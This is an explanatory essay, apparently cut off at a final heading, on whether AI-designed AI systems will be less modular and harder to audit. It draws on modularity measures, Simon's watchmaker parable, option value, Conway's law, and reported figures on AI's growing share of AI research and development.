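# Will AI-Designed AI Systems Be Less Modular and Harder to Audit?

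## What does it mean for a system to be modular?

A system is modular when it divides into parts that people can understand, change or replace largely one at a time. Most engineered things are modular to some degree. A mechanic can change a car's tyres without knowing how its fuel injection works, and a programmer can rewrite the code that draws text in a web browser without touching the code that stores passwords. Modularity matters for artificial intelligence because someone checking a large system can rarely understand it all at once. They have to check each part and then the connections between them, which works only if the system has parts that can be understood separately.

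Until recently, people designed nearly every part of an AI system except the numbers set by training. AI systems now do a growing share of this design work. Human engineers have strong reasons to divide what they build into separate parts. It is an open question whether AI systems will do the same, and how much harder their designs will be to examine if they don't.

### Modules, interfaces and coupling

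A *module* is a part of a system whose elements depend strongly on one another and weakly on the rest of the system. Definitions vary, but *Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) finds that most share the idea of "interdependence within modules and independence between modules". *Coupling* is the degree to which changing one part requires or causes changes in another. An *interface* is the agreed, limited channel through which one module affects another.

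The opposite extreme from modular design is *integral design*, in which parts share functions, so nobody can understand or change one part alone. In many motorcycles, the engine block also serves as a load-bearing piece of the frame. This saves weight, but an engineer who wants a different engine also has to reconsider the frame. MacCormack and colleagues point out that a complex program, meaning one with many parts, can still be modular if few dependencies run between those parts.

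Few real systems divide into fully independent parts. In *The architecture of complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. His example is a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly, whose walls between rooms insulate well, and whose partitions between cubicles within each room barely insulate. If the cubicles start at very different temperatures, after a few hours the temperature is nearly uniform within each room but still differs between rooms. After a few days, it is nearly uniform throughout the building.

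Over short periods, then, each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Over long periods the other rooms do affect it, but only through their average temperatures, so nobody needs to know which cubicle was the warm one. Once each room has settled, a single thermometer per room is enough to follow the building. Simon put the same point in terms of a table of the heat flow between every pair of cubicles. If one sorts the cubicles by room, the large numbers all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks lies below some small threshold. How many systems qualify depends on how low one sets the threshold. (Simon also had a parable about watchmakers to explain why such systems should be common.)

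Paul Cilliers, who wrote the introduction to a later reprint of Simon's paper, found this picture "a little optimistic". He argued that the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict in general. If he is right, a weak link may still have a strong effect. In software, for example, one wrong value in a shared settings file can stop every program that reads the file.

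Programmers decide what passes between the parts of a program. In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas gave them a rule for this, called *information hiding*. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007), in *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, summarize it as the separation of a module's internal details from its external interfaces. A wall socket is an everyday example. Its standard fixes the voltage and the shape of the pins, and a kettle designer needs to know those two things but nothing about the power station. The electricity company can replace a gas plant with a wind farm without telling kettle owners.

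The rule takes some discipline to follow. A programmer may notice that a module happens to return its results in alphabetical order and start to rely on this, although the interface never specified it. After that, nobody can safely change the order. The coupling between the two parts is undocumented, so a reviewer who trusts the written interface will miss it.

### Two measures of modularity

*Propagation cost* is the average share of a system's components that a change to one component can reach through chains of dependency. MacCormack and colleagues compute it from a square table with one row and one column per component and a 1 wherever the row's component depends directly on the column's. Multiplying the table by itself gives the dependencies that run through one intermediate component, multiplying by the original table again gives those that run through two, and so on. They add all these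 tables, along with one that counts each component as reaching itself. The propagation cost is the share of nonzero cells in the sum.

Take six components, A to F, in two groups of three, and let every component depend on everything else in its group.

- With no link between the groups, a change to any component can reach three components, itself included. That makes 6 × 3 = 18 filled cells out of 36, a propagation cost of 50%.
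- Now let A depend on D. A change to D can reach A, and through A it can reach B and C. A change to E or F can reach D and then follow the same route. Changes in the second group can therefore reach all six components, while changes in the first group still reach three. The total is 18 + 9 = 27 out of 36, or 75%.
- If D also comes to depend on A, a change anywhere can reach everything: 36 out of 36, or 100%.

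Adding two dependencies to the first design's twelve doubled its score. This sensitivity is useful because a person reading one part of a program tends to overlook indirect routes. But propagation cost counts every link fully, however weak, so the nearly decomposable building in Simon's example would score 100%. The score measures how much of the system a change could reach, and most changes reach much less.

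The score also depends on size. A system split into two isolated groups of equal size scores 50% and one split into ten scores 10%, even if the groups themselves are equally tangled. MacCormack and colleagues report that the score stayed constant or fell as the system grew in every code base they had analysed, so a fair comparison needs systems of similar size that do similar jobs.

An average can also hide how dependencies are distributed. In their 2007 paper, MacCormack and colleagues describe two designs with eight components each. In one, the components form four tightly coupled pairs. In the other, four components form a tight cluster and the remaining four depend on nothing. The propagation costs are similar, at 25% and about 31%, but a reviewer never has to consider more than two components at once in the first design and has to consider four in the second.

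Researchers also differ on what counts as a dependency. For software, MacCormack and colleagues count function calls between source files, where an instruction in one file runs code in another. Other researchers have inferred dependencies from records of which files programmers tend to change together. This second method can detect couplings that no function call reveals, such as the alphabetical order above, but it requires a reliable history of changes.

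Network scientists use a different measure, the *modularity score*, or Q. It expresses how far the links inside a network's groups exceed what chance would give:

Q = Σᵢ [ Lᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the network, Lᵢ is the number of links with both ends in group i, and dᵢ is the number of link ends that belong to members of group i. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share we would expect to fall there if the same link ends were paired at random. The sum runs over all groups.

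A Q near zero means that the groups contain about as many links as chance would put there, and a negative Q means that they contain fewer. A high Q means that most links fall inside groups. Q is always below 1, and for two groups it cannot exceed 0.5. If each mutually dependent pair counts as one link and nothing joins the two groups, the six components have six links, three in each group. Each group then contributes 3/6 − (6/12)² = 0.25, so Q reaches the maximum of 0.5. Joining A to D adds a seventh link and lowers Q to about 0.36.

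So the same connection that can raise propagation cost from 50% to 100% lowers Q by less than a third. The groups are still easy to see, but a change in either one can now reach the other. Q is more useful for finding the parts of an unfamiliar network, while propagation cost is more useful for certifying that a change in one place is harmless elsewhere. Q also depends on how the network is divided into groups. Researchers usually let a program search for the grouping with the highest Q, and such a search will find some apparent structure even in a random network. A Q value therefore means little unless it is compared with values for similar random networks.

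### The three layers of an AI system

"Modular" means something different in each of the three layers that make up an AI system.

The *trained weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. A module in this layer would be a group of weights that does one job and that researchers could alter or remove with little effect on the network's other jobs. Nobody defines these groups in advance. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the network's errors, and if modules form, researchers have to find them afterwards.

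The level above the weights is the *architecture and training recipe*. The architecture specifies what kinds of layers the network has, how many there are, and what passes from one to the next. The recipe covers the data, the objective, and the settings and schedule of the training run. This level is modular to the extent that a team can swap one ingredient, such as the rule for updating the weights, without having to retune all the others.

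The *surrounding software* prepares the data, runs the training, delivers the finished model to users, connects it to tools, and filters and logs what it does. "Modular" has its ordinary engineering sense here. The modules are files, packages and services, and propagation cost applies directly.

These layers can differ in modularity. A few hundred lines of tidy code can define a network whose weights nobody knows how to divide into modules. An auditor who reads that code will learn how people made the network but very little about what it computes. So a finding about AI-written code is not evidence about weights, or vice versa.

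### Degrees of AI design

In an *AI-designed system*, an AI or an automated search chose most of the structure, even if people set the goal. The weights of every neural network already meet this definition, because an optimization procedure chose them. For that layer, the open question is whether AI designers will pick architectures and training recipes that lead to more or less modular weights than the ones people pick. In the other two layers, AI designers could replace human ones to different degrees.

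In the most limited form of AI-designed AI, people list the permitted building blocks and ways of joining them, and a program tries combinations and keeps those that score best on some test. The blocks may end up connected in strange ways, but a person wrote each block and can explain it.

A language model that proposes and tests code can search a much larger space, which includes any design that can be written as code. The model changes a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the better versions become the starting points for further changes. People still write the test and often the first version of the program. That version may already be divided into modules, and the model's changes may then keep that division or gradually break it down.

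An *agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Teams of agents may work with very little human direction. They can split up a project, write the pieces and put them together, while people set the goal and check in occasionally. The agents may then also choose the interfaces, which are what a human reviewer would most want to rely on.

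### Audit, interpretability, verification and oversight

These four words overlap in everyday use, but a loss of modularity would affect each of the four activities differently.

An *audit* is an examination, by someone other than the builder, of whether a system has the properties claimed for it. Outsiders can examine a company's claims about its own work in the same way. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them relied on redacted material. Restricted access can therefore limit an audit as much as a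 system's structure does, since even perfect modularity doesn't help an outsider who isn't allowed to see the system or report what they saw.

*Interpretability* is the study of what a trained network computes internally and how. It examines the network's weights, for which there is no designer's plan. *Verification* means showing, by proof or exhaustive checking, that a system meets a stated specification. It gives the most certain answer of the four, but only about whether the system meets the specification, which someone must first write precisely.

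*Oversight*, the broadest term, is people's ability to examine, monitor, investigate and correct AI systems. Some of it requires no knowledge of a system's internals. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, says that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look, and that around 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. This monitoring looks at behaviour, so it could continue unchanged if the agents' internals became more tangled. But it would be harder to find out why an agent misbehaved and to fix the cause without breaking something else.

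### How much of AI development AI now does

The question has practical importance because AI systems are taking on more of the work of designing AI. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI added that, for now, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

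Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into research and engineering. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. On the engineering side, Anthropic reported in an amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code base in September 2026. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site, summarizes the filing.

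The share of code that an AI writes is an upper bound, perhaps a loose one, on the share of structure that it chooses. An engineer who settles the interfaces and asks Claude to fill in the code between them has still designed the system, even if Claude wrote nearly all of it. A second figure from the same filing may matter more for modularity. In the third quarter of 2026, 金融界 reports, each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Reviewers can't read that much more code with the same attention, so they have to rely heavily on the boundaries between parts, whoever drew them.

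Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced regular indicators of how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The main result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), was that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and collaborates on more than 90% of it. The share that Claude leads had been below 1% in February, according to IT之家. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

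"Leads" is defined here by a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI works with no human intervention. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. None of the measured work had reached AL5. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work logs, chat messages and other documents from July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The 26% is therefore Claude's estimate of its own role and is best treated as rough, but the rise since February is large enough that a moderate grading error would not change the overall trend much.

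METR's assessment focused on results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at about that level, which is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic stated in its filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

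## Why do people build in modules, and would a machine?

Whether AI systems will divide what they design into modules depends partly on why people do it. A designer that didn't forget things or need meetings would have fewer reasons to, but some reasons come from the problems themselves and apply to any designer. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, give modularization three purposes: to make complexity manageable, to let work proceed in parallel, and to accommodate an uncertain future. All three depend on human limits, but to very different degrees.

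### Memory and communication

People can hold only a few things in mind at once, so they build parts they can use without keeping the details in mind. A programmer who calls a sorting function needs to remember what it does, but not how it works. A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, but that window holds far more code than anyone can keep in their head. Limited memory therefore gives a machine a reason to divide a very large system, though not as finely as a person would.

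People build in modules partly because the members of a large group can't all talk to each other. A team of 500 contains 124,750 pairs of people. Intel's team for the Itanium processor grew to about that size, and the engineers split into groups that each worked on one piece of the chip. This division also cut out some conversations that the engineers turned out to need. According to an account quoted in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004), the chip was far too big to manufacture economically when the team first put the pieces together in 1996. Later, engineers made slight design changes to speed up slow signals, which upset the timing elsewhere, until a change to one module could "ripple through the work of several hundred other people".

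AI agents that are copies of one model also have to communicate, though they can do it quickly, and one agent can read the whole record of another's work. But the others don't have what an agent has found out in the past hour until it shares it, and that information then takes up room in their context windows. So coordination takes less effort than it does among people, but it still takes some. If products tend to copy the structure of the organizations that build them, as Conway's law holds, easier communication might also leave fewer boundaries to copy.

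### Interruptions and errors

In Simon's parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each. If the phone rings while Tempus is working, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies, and when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

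If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part, Tempus has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 0.00004) chance of finishing a whole watch without interruption, and Hora has a 0.99¹⁰ (about 0.90) chance of finishing a subassembly. Simon estimated that Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long to make a watch, by multiplying three ratios. Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly and loses about 20 times as much work per interruption (100 parts against 5), but Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies.

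An exact calculation gives about half that. If each part carries an interruption risk of p, the expected number of parts a watchmaker must add before completing an assembly of n parts is:

E = [(1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1] / p

This comes to about 2.3 million parts per watch for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora (about 10.6 per assembly), so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's shortcut overestimates this ratio because it counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts. Interrupted attempts use five, but nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten.

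Simon warned his readers not to take the number seriously, and it depends heavily on the risk of interruption. If that risk is 0.1% per part, Tempus needs only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. Below about 0.02%, Tempus is faster because Hora has 110 extra pieces to join. The result also assumes that an interruption destroys everything unfinished, though a good clamp could prevent that loss.

The watchmaker argument applies to any builder that makes mistakes, not only to humans, because both watchmakers know exactly how to build a watch. When the risk of an error per part is small, the chance of finishing without one depends almost entirely on that risk multiplied by the number of parts. A machine that makes a tenth as many errors per step can therefore build something ten times as large without modules and have the same odds of success. Software builders can also save unfinished work, which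 protects them from crashes but helps much less with a mistake that nobody notices until many later steps depend on it.

### Reuse and parallel work

Modules also let a designer reuse a part or an overall plan. *The Value and Costs of Modularity* (Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from jet engines. Rolls-Royce's three-shaft engine has three compressors, each of which a separate turbine can drive at its best speed. In its competitors' two-shaft engines, the fan and the first compressor stages share a shaft, which has to turn slowly enough to keep the fan tips below the speed of sound. This leaves more of the compression to the high-pressure compressor. Rolls-Royce increased the thrust of its more modular design from 42,000 to 115,000 pounds. Pratt & Whitney increased the thrust of its JT9D from 44,250 to 56,000 pounds before it had to develop a new family of engines.

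Reuse saved Rolls-Royce a lot because new jet engines are expensive to develop. If a machine can write custom software in minutes, it saves much less by reusing an old program. However, people have already found many of the faults in a program that has been in use for ten years, so reusing it also reduces the testing needed. Reuse should therefore remain attractive to any designer wherever testing is slow or expensive.

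Any designer in a hurry has a reason to build in modules, because they allow work to proceed in parallel. A hundred agents finish a project sooner than one only if they seldom have to wait for each other, so the parts must be mostly independent. A single agent that works very fast has less need to share the job.

### The value of changing one part at a time

If a redesign turns out worse than the original, the designer can keep the original. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, treat this as an option in the financial sense, a right without an obligation. The value of a module's option depends on how much the results of redesigning it might vary, the cost of each experiment, and how visible the module is to the rest of the system. To value a modular system, they add up the values of the options for all its modules and subtract the cost of creating the modular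 architecture.

Suppose a company runs a delivery app with a route planner and a payment page. Redesigning either one is equally likely to raise or lower yearly profit by $10,000, and the company can measure the effect before deciding whether to keep the redesign.

If the two parts are tangled, the company has to accept or reject both redesigns at once. A quarter of the time, both are improvements and the company gains $20,000. Half the time, one redesign's gain cancels the other's loss. In the remaining quarter, both are worse, so the company keeps the old app. The average gain is $5,000. If the parts are separate, the company can keep a better route planner and throw away a worse payment page, so each part brings in $5,000 on average, for a total of $10,000.

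With more than one attempt, the company keeps the best result. The expected gains are then:

| Attempts at each redesign | Separate parts | Tangled parts | Advantage of separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $8,750 | $6,250 |
| 5 | $19,375 | $15,254 | $4,121 |
| 10 | $19,980 | $18,874 | $1,106 |
| 20 | $20,000 | $19,937 | $63 |

Separate parts always do at least as well as tangled ones, but their advantage shrinks after the second attempt. If separating the parts costs $4,000, partly in work on the interface and partly in lost performance, it is barely worth it for a company that can afford five attempts and not worth it for one that can afford ten.

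The option argument doesn't require a human designer. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* applies it to costly processes whose results are uncertain beforehand and can be ranked afterwards. Experiments by people and by AI systems both fit that description. But the option's value depends on what each attempt costs, and AI systems are making many kinds of attempt cheaper.

### What modules cost

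The costs represented by the $4,000 in the example can be large in practice. According to Brusoni and colleagues, Karl Ulrich argued in 1995 that a company should choose an integral design if it cares most about performance, because only an integral design lets engineers optimize the product as a whole. He recommended modular designs to companies that want variety and easy upgrades. A module built to fit many products usually has capacity that a given product doesn't need, and a boundary between two parts prevents them from sharing a job the way the motorcycle's engine and frame do.

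Good boundaries are also hard to find. Brusoni and colleagues point out that the designer must understand precisely what the product does, which component does what, and how the components interact. Intel's engineers evidently lacked some of this understanding when they divided up the Itanium.

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated what happens when a designer draws module boundaries in the wrong places. Their product consists of 30 yes-or-no decisions that fall into five groups of six, with strong effects inside each group and weak ones between groups. The designer doesn't know this and splits the decisions into some number of equal-sized modules. In each period, every module's team picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if that would raise the module's own score, ignoring any effect on other modules. The product's score is the average contribution of all 30 decisions, and a random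 design scores about 0.5.

After 100 periods, the correct five modules scored 0.680 on average, and a single undivided block scored 0.663. With 30 modules of one decision each, the score fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 without improving, because each time a team reversed its decision, it changed the conditions for other teams, which then reversed theirs. Designs with three or six modules did about as well as the correct one. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that a designer who is unsure of the boundaries should err on the side of too few modules. When firms improved only by copying whole modules from one another, however, too many modules did less harm than too few.

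The undivided block was slow partly because it tried one change per period while the five modules tried five. By period 1,000 it had reached 0.6847, slightly above the level at which the five modules had stopped improving. The gap is small enough to be noise, but the result suggests that a designer who can try enough changes loses little or nothing by leaving the product undivided.

Brusoni and colleagues also find that finer modules speed up the search, but they disagree with Ethiraj and Levinthal about which designs get stuck. In their account, modular search climbs quickly to a *local optimum*, a design that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere. Integral search, which leaves the design undivided, wastes time on nonsensical combinations but can eventually reach the better design. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, the undivided design risks settling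 too early, and the most finely divided one never settles.

I think the size of the permitted changes explains much of this disagreement.

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's model, the designer changes only one decision at a time, even when the design isn't divided into modules, so it can't jump to a distant design. Fang and Kim replicated that model alongside a rival one in *The power and limits of modularity* (2018) and found that a significant part of the rival's advantage came from changing several decisions at once.

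Whether badly placed module boundaries hinder a designer also depends on how the designer judges changes. Fang and Kim (2023), in *Is modularity robust to misfits?*, found that a mismatch between an organization and the system it works on did no harm, and sometimes helped, when groups searched separately but evaluated the alternatives for the organization as a whole. An AI designer that retests the entire system after every change does something similar, so it can tolerate badly placed boundaries, but a human reviewer who relies on those boundaries will miss the effects that cross them.

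### What cheaper search and coordination would change

A boundary between modules is worth having when the search, communication and lost work it saves outweigh the performance it sacrifices and the effort of designing the interface. AI designers can try more alternatives, pass on information faster and perhaps make fewer errors per step, so a boundary saves them less. It sacrifices just as much performance, because an engine block that doubles as part of the frame saves the same weight whether a person or an AI designs it. So if nothing else changes, the best design for an AI is more integrated.

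But AI will probably also make interfaces cheaper to define and revise. Suppose the whole $4,000 in the delivery app example was interface work, and AI cuts it to $400. A company that makes ten attempts should then separate the parts again, while one that makes twenty should still leave them tangled. The prediction therefore holds only if the costs of search and coordination fall faster than the cost of interfaces, or if lost performance makes up most of a boundary's cost.

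The number of tangled parts also limits what a designer can achieve by making more attempts. One attempt at the tangled app has a one in four chance of improving both parts. With ten tangled parts, the chance that all of them improve is about one in a thousand, and with 30 it is about one in a billion. Doubling the number of attempts lets the designer handle only one more part. A thousandfold drop in the compute needed for each attempt would therefore justify merging some small modules, but not tangling a whole operating system.

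This limit applies to designers that try combinations blindly. Neural network training instead calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, so it can improve billions of connected weights without first dividing them into groups. The difficulty of search is therefore little reason to expect modules to form in the weights.

Competition may favour modules even where they lead to worse designs. Brusoni and colleagues found that in complex but stable environments, firms that divided their problems too finely had an evolutionary advantage because they improved faster. In highly volatile environments, modular search was inefficient, contrary to the usual view that modules help firms prepare for change. Modules make it easy to change individual parts but hard to change the boundaries between them. When a new kind of recording head disrupted the hard-disk industry, Fujitsu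 coped well because it had kept investing in knowledge of the whole system, even though outside suppliers made many of the components. An AI system that can consider a whole product at once might have the same advantage.

### Search and design

Modules can make a product better or cheaper, and Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) adds that people also divide things in order to explain them. Flint describes design as a loop between *construction* and *factorization*. In construction, the designer puts materials together until something works. In factorization, the designer rearranges the result into pieces that each have a "helpful story", an account that is both simple and accurate. For example, the story that a database has tables and rows describes little of what is in the computer's memory, but a programmer who believes it will rarely be unpleasantly surprised.

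Search, in Flint's sense, involves only construction. An optimization process evaluates many candidates and keeps whichever scores best. The score doesn't reward candidates for being easy to explain, and most candidates that work are hard to explain. Flint asks the reader to imagine going through every valid Python program, nearly all of which would be tangled. Even if a search began with a well-divided program, most changes that raised its score would make it a little less tidy.

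The essay's main example is sorting whole numbers. Someone could train a neural network on unlimited examples until it passed every test. But the tests would always have a longest list and a largest number, and nobody could be sure how the network would handle anything beyond them. If lives depended on the answer, Flint would want to take the network apart and work out what each piece did. With an ordinary sorting program, the author has already done most of that work, and a reader can check each step.

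Flint overstates the contrast between human design and search in places. Search doesn't need explanations, but other pressures can still lead it to produce separable parts. Flint acknowledges that a genome can store only a limited amount of information, which pushes evolution somewhat towards bodies with such parts. *Evolution of Modularity* reports that living things are highly modular at several scales. But these parts don't come with an explanation of how they work, and biologists are still working out how trees function after centuries of study.

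Language models that write code don't fit neatly on either side of Flint's distinction. They learned from programs that people had divided up and documented, so they may factorize by imitation. Developers then often train them on whether their code passes tests, which rewards only construction. Whether the models keep factorizing will depend on whether it also helps them pass the tests.

### Why capable machines may still need modules

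There is a good argument that modularity will help machine designers too. Any designer, however capable, can consider only a limited amount at once and has to revise what it builds. Thirty yes-or-no decisions have about a billion combinations, and sixty have about a billion billion. Adding memory can't keep up with this growth for long, so a designer of large systems has to ignore most interactions most of the time, which is safe only if most of them are weak. Simon called a system whose parts interact only weakly "nearly decomposable", and by this argument anyone who works on a large system piece by piece, human or not, needs it to have that property.

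The argument for modules is stronger when a system has to be revised. MacCormack and colleagues followed a commercial software product through six major versions over 15 years. Tightly coupled components were more likely to survive from one version to the next and more likely to undergo unexpected changes in their dependencies that were unrelated to new functions. The components that programmers added were also more modular than the old ones. People maintained this product, so the study doesn't show how much difficulty the same coupling would cause a machine. But a machine that changes a component still has to find out what else the change affects, and there is more to check when components are tightly coupled.

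The case for building in modules varies by layer of the AI system. The surrounding software has to keep running while its designers change it, so they have good reason to keep it modular. Full-scale trials of an architecture or training recipe are very expensive, which favours ingredients that designers can test separately in small runs. The case is weakest for the weights, because developers can change them by further training without knowing what each weight does. The weights are also the layer that people already find hardest to understand.

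Even where machines need modules, those modules may not suit people. The size of part a designer can manage depends on how much it can take in at once. Suppose an AI agent can take in 100,000 lines of code at once and divides a system into parts of that size, each with a clean interface. This is a good modular design for the agent, but a human reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read one module.

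## Does the structure of a team shape its code?

How much an agent can read at once may determine the size of its modules, but when several agents work together, how they divide the work may determine where the boundaries between modules fall. An old idea about human programmers, called the *mirroring hypothesis* or Conway's law, holds that a product's structure corresponds to the structure of the organization that made it. Well over a hundred studies provide evidence on people, but the evidence on AI agents is thin and mostly indirect.

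### Conway's argument

In 1967 the programmer Melvin Conway sent a paper called *How Do Committees Invent?* to the *Harvard Business Review*. Conway later recalled that the journal rejected it because he hadn't proved his thesis. The magazine *Datamation* printed the paper in April 1968, and Fred Brooks called its thesis Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

The article reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law* argues that someone needs a rough idea of a system's parts before anyone can assign the design work. Assigning the work then narrows the choice of designs, because each group looks for solutions within its own assignment, and two groups that can't communicate can't pursue a design that requires them to talk to each other.

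Conway then compares two diagrams. In one, the points are the parts of a system and the lines are the interfaces between them. In the other, the points are design groups, and lines join the groups that coordinate with each other. The argument has four steps:

1. Some group designed each part. A single group may have designed several.
2. If two parts connect, their designers must have agreed on an interface, so the two groups communicated.
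3. If two parts don't connect, their designers had nothing to negotiate, so no line joins the two groups.
4. The two diagrams therefore match. If every part had its own group, they are identical. If one group designed several parts, those parts shrink to a single point in the diagram of the organization.

In one of Conway's examples, a research organization assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. (A compiler translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run.) The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three. But the organization had estimated the difficulty of each job before it assigned the people, so the harder compiler might have needed more phases anyway.

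The third step of the argument is the weakest, since two groups can talk every day without connecting their parts. The second step also has a gap, because a programmer can connect to someone else's part by reading its published interface or its code, without speaking to the author. Poor communication still restricts the connections a team can make on purpose, though good communication doesn't force it to make any. Colyer, in *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*, draws a similar lesson from the paper, that the structure of a design organization limits which designs it can consider.

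Conway also explained why large systems tend to break apart during development. A manager who misses a deadline without using everyone available looks negligent, so managers add people before anyone understands the design. The number of possible conversations then grows so fast that the organization has to restrict who talks to whom, and the system breaks apart where communication is restricted.

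### The same product from two kinds of organization

MacCormack and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing programs that do the same job but come from different kinds of organization. Some came from open-source projects, whose volunteers work in many places for many employers and have no formal authority over one another (a "loosely coupled" organization). Others came from small, dedicated teams who mostly worked together at one site (a "tightly coupled" organization). If products mirror organizations, the volunteers should write the more modular code.

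The pairing was necessary because a spreadsheet and an operating system would probably differ in structure no matter who wrote them. MacCormack and colleagues also matched the programs by size where they could. They considered only open-source projects with at least 300 source files, since many smaller ones are the work of one or two people. Companies rarely show outsiders their code, so for some products the researchers used the first version that a company had released publicly. Berkeley DB, a database, had an open-source licence, but a handful of developers working closely together wrote it, so the researchers counted it as the product of a tightly coupled organization.

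MacCormack and colleagues calculated each program's propagation cost, here the average share of source files that a change to one file could affect.

| Product | Loosely coupled organization | Tightly coupled organization | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% | 2.3 |
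| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux (another version), 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% | 3.8 |

In all five pairs, the open-source product, which came from the more loosely coupled organization, was more modular, and each difference was statistically significant. If organization had no effect, the open-source product would be more modular in all five pairs about 3% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the largest difference as a factor of eight, but the paper's own figures work out to about six.

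The number of direct calls explains little of this. Gnumeric has slightly more of them than StarCalc relative to its size, yet less than half the propagation cost, because the calls chain together differently. In Berkeley DB, a change to one file can reach 43% of the others, though an architect looking at the folders might think it the more modular database because its files are divided into a large number of very small modules. MacCormack and colleagues remark that the commercial managers they work with almost always believe their designs are highly modular.

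Gnumeric scored much worse than the other open-source programs, so MacCormack and colleagues looked at who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and four people had made about 70%. In the Apache web server, whose propagation cost at a similar size was below 1%, the busiest contributor made less than 7% of the changes and the top four made less than 25%. Gnumeric's team was therefore not very loosely organized, which fits the hypothesis. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and StarCalc, which is also a spreadsheet, has the highest propagation cost among the company products, so spreadsheets may just be harder to divide into modules.

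### What else could explain the difference?

Limits on communication are one possible cause. Developers who share an office can ask a colleague how another module works inside and use that knowledge to make their own module run faster. Volunteers who never meet create fewer of these dependencies between modules.

MacCormack and colleagues point out that deliberate choice would produce the same pattern. An open-source founder needs a modular design to attract volunteers, because someone with a free weekend can't contribute to a program that takes months to understand. A company can pay people to learn a tangled program, and it may care more about speed and features. Selection could also produce the pattern without anyone choosing modularity. The study included only successful projects, and if volunteers join modular projects and ignore tangled ones, the successful open-source projects will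 be modular even if the average one isn't.

If limits on communication cause the effect, the way a company arranges its agents should affect how their code is structured. But if the cause is the need to attract volunteers, the study provides little evidence about agents, because they work on whatever they are assigned.

Open-source projects also tend to start after a type of product has matured, so their founders can learn from earlier products. The version of MyBooks in the study dates from the early 1990s, and work on GnuCash began in 1997. This objection applies less to Linux and Solaris because they developed at about the same time and both drew on the older UNIX system. Solaris still scored three times as high as Linux, even though it has nearly twice as many files, which should if anything have lowered its score.

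The sample also contains fewer independent cases than products. Linux appears twice, and StarWriter and StarCalc come from one company's office suite, so they may share that company's habits. The two kinds of organization also differ in their goals, location, authority and pay, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these matters.

### Where mirroring holds and where it breaks

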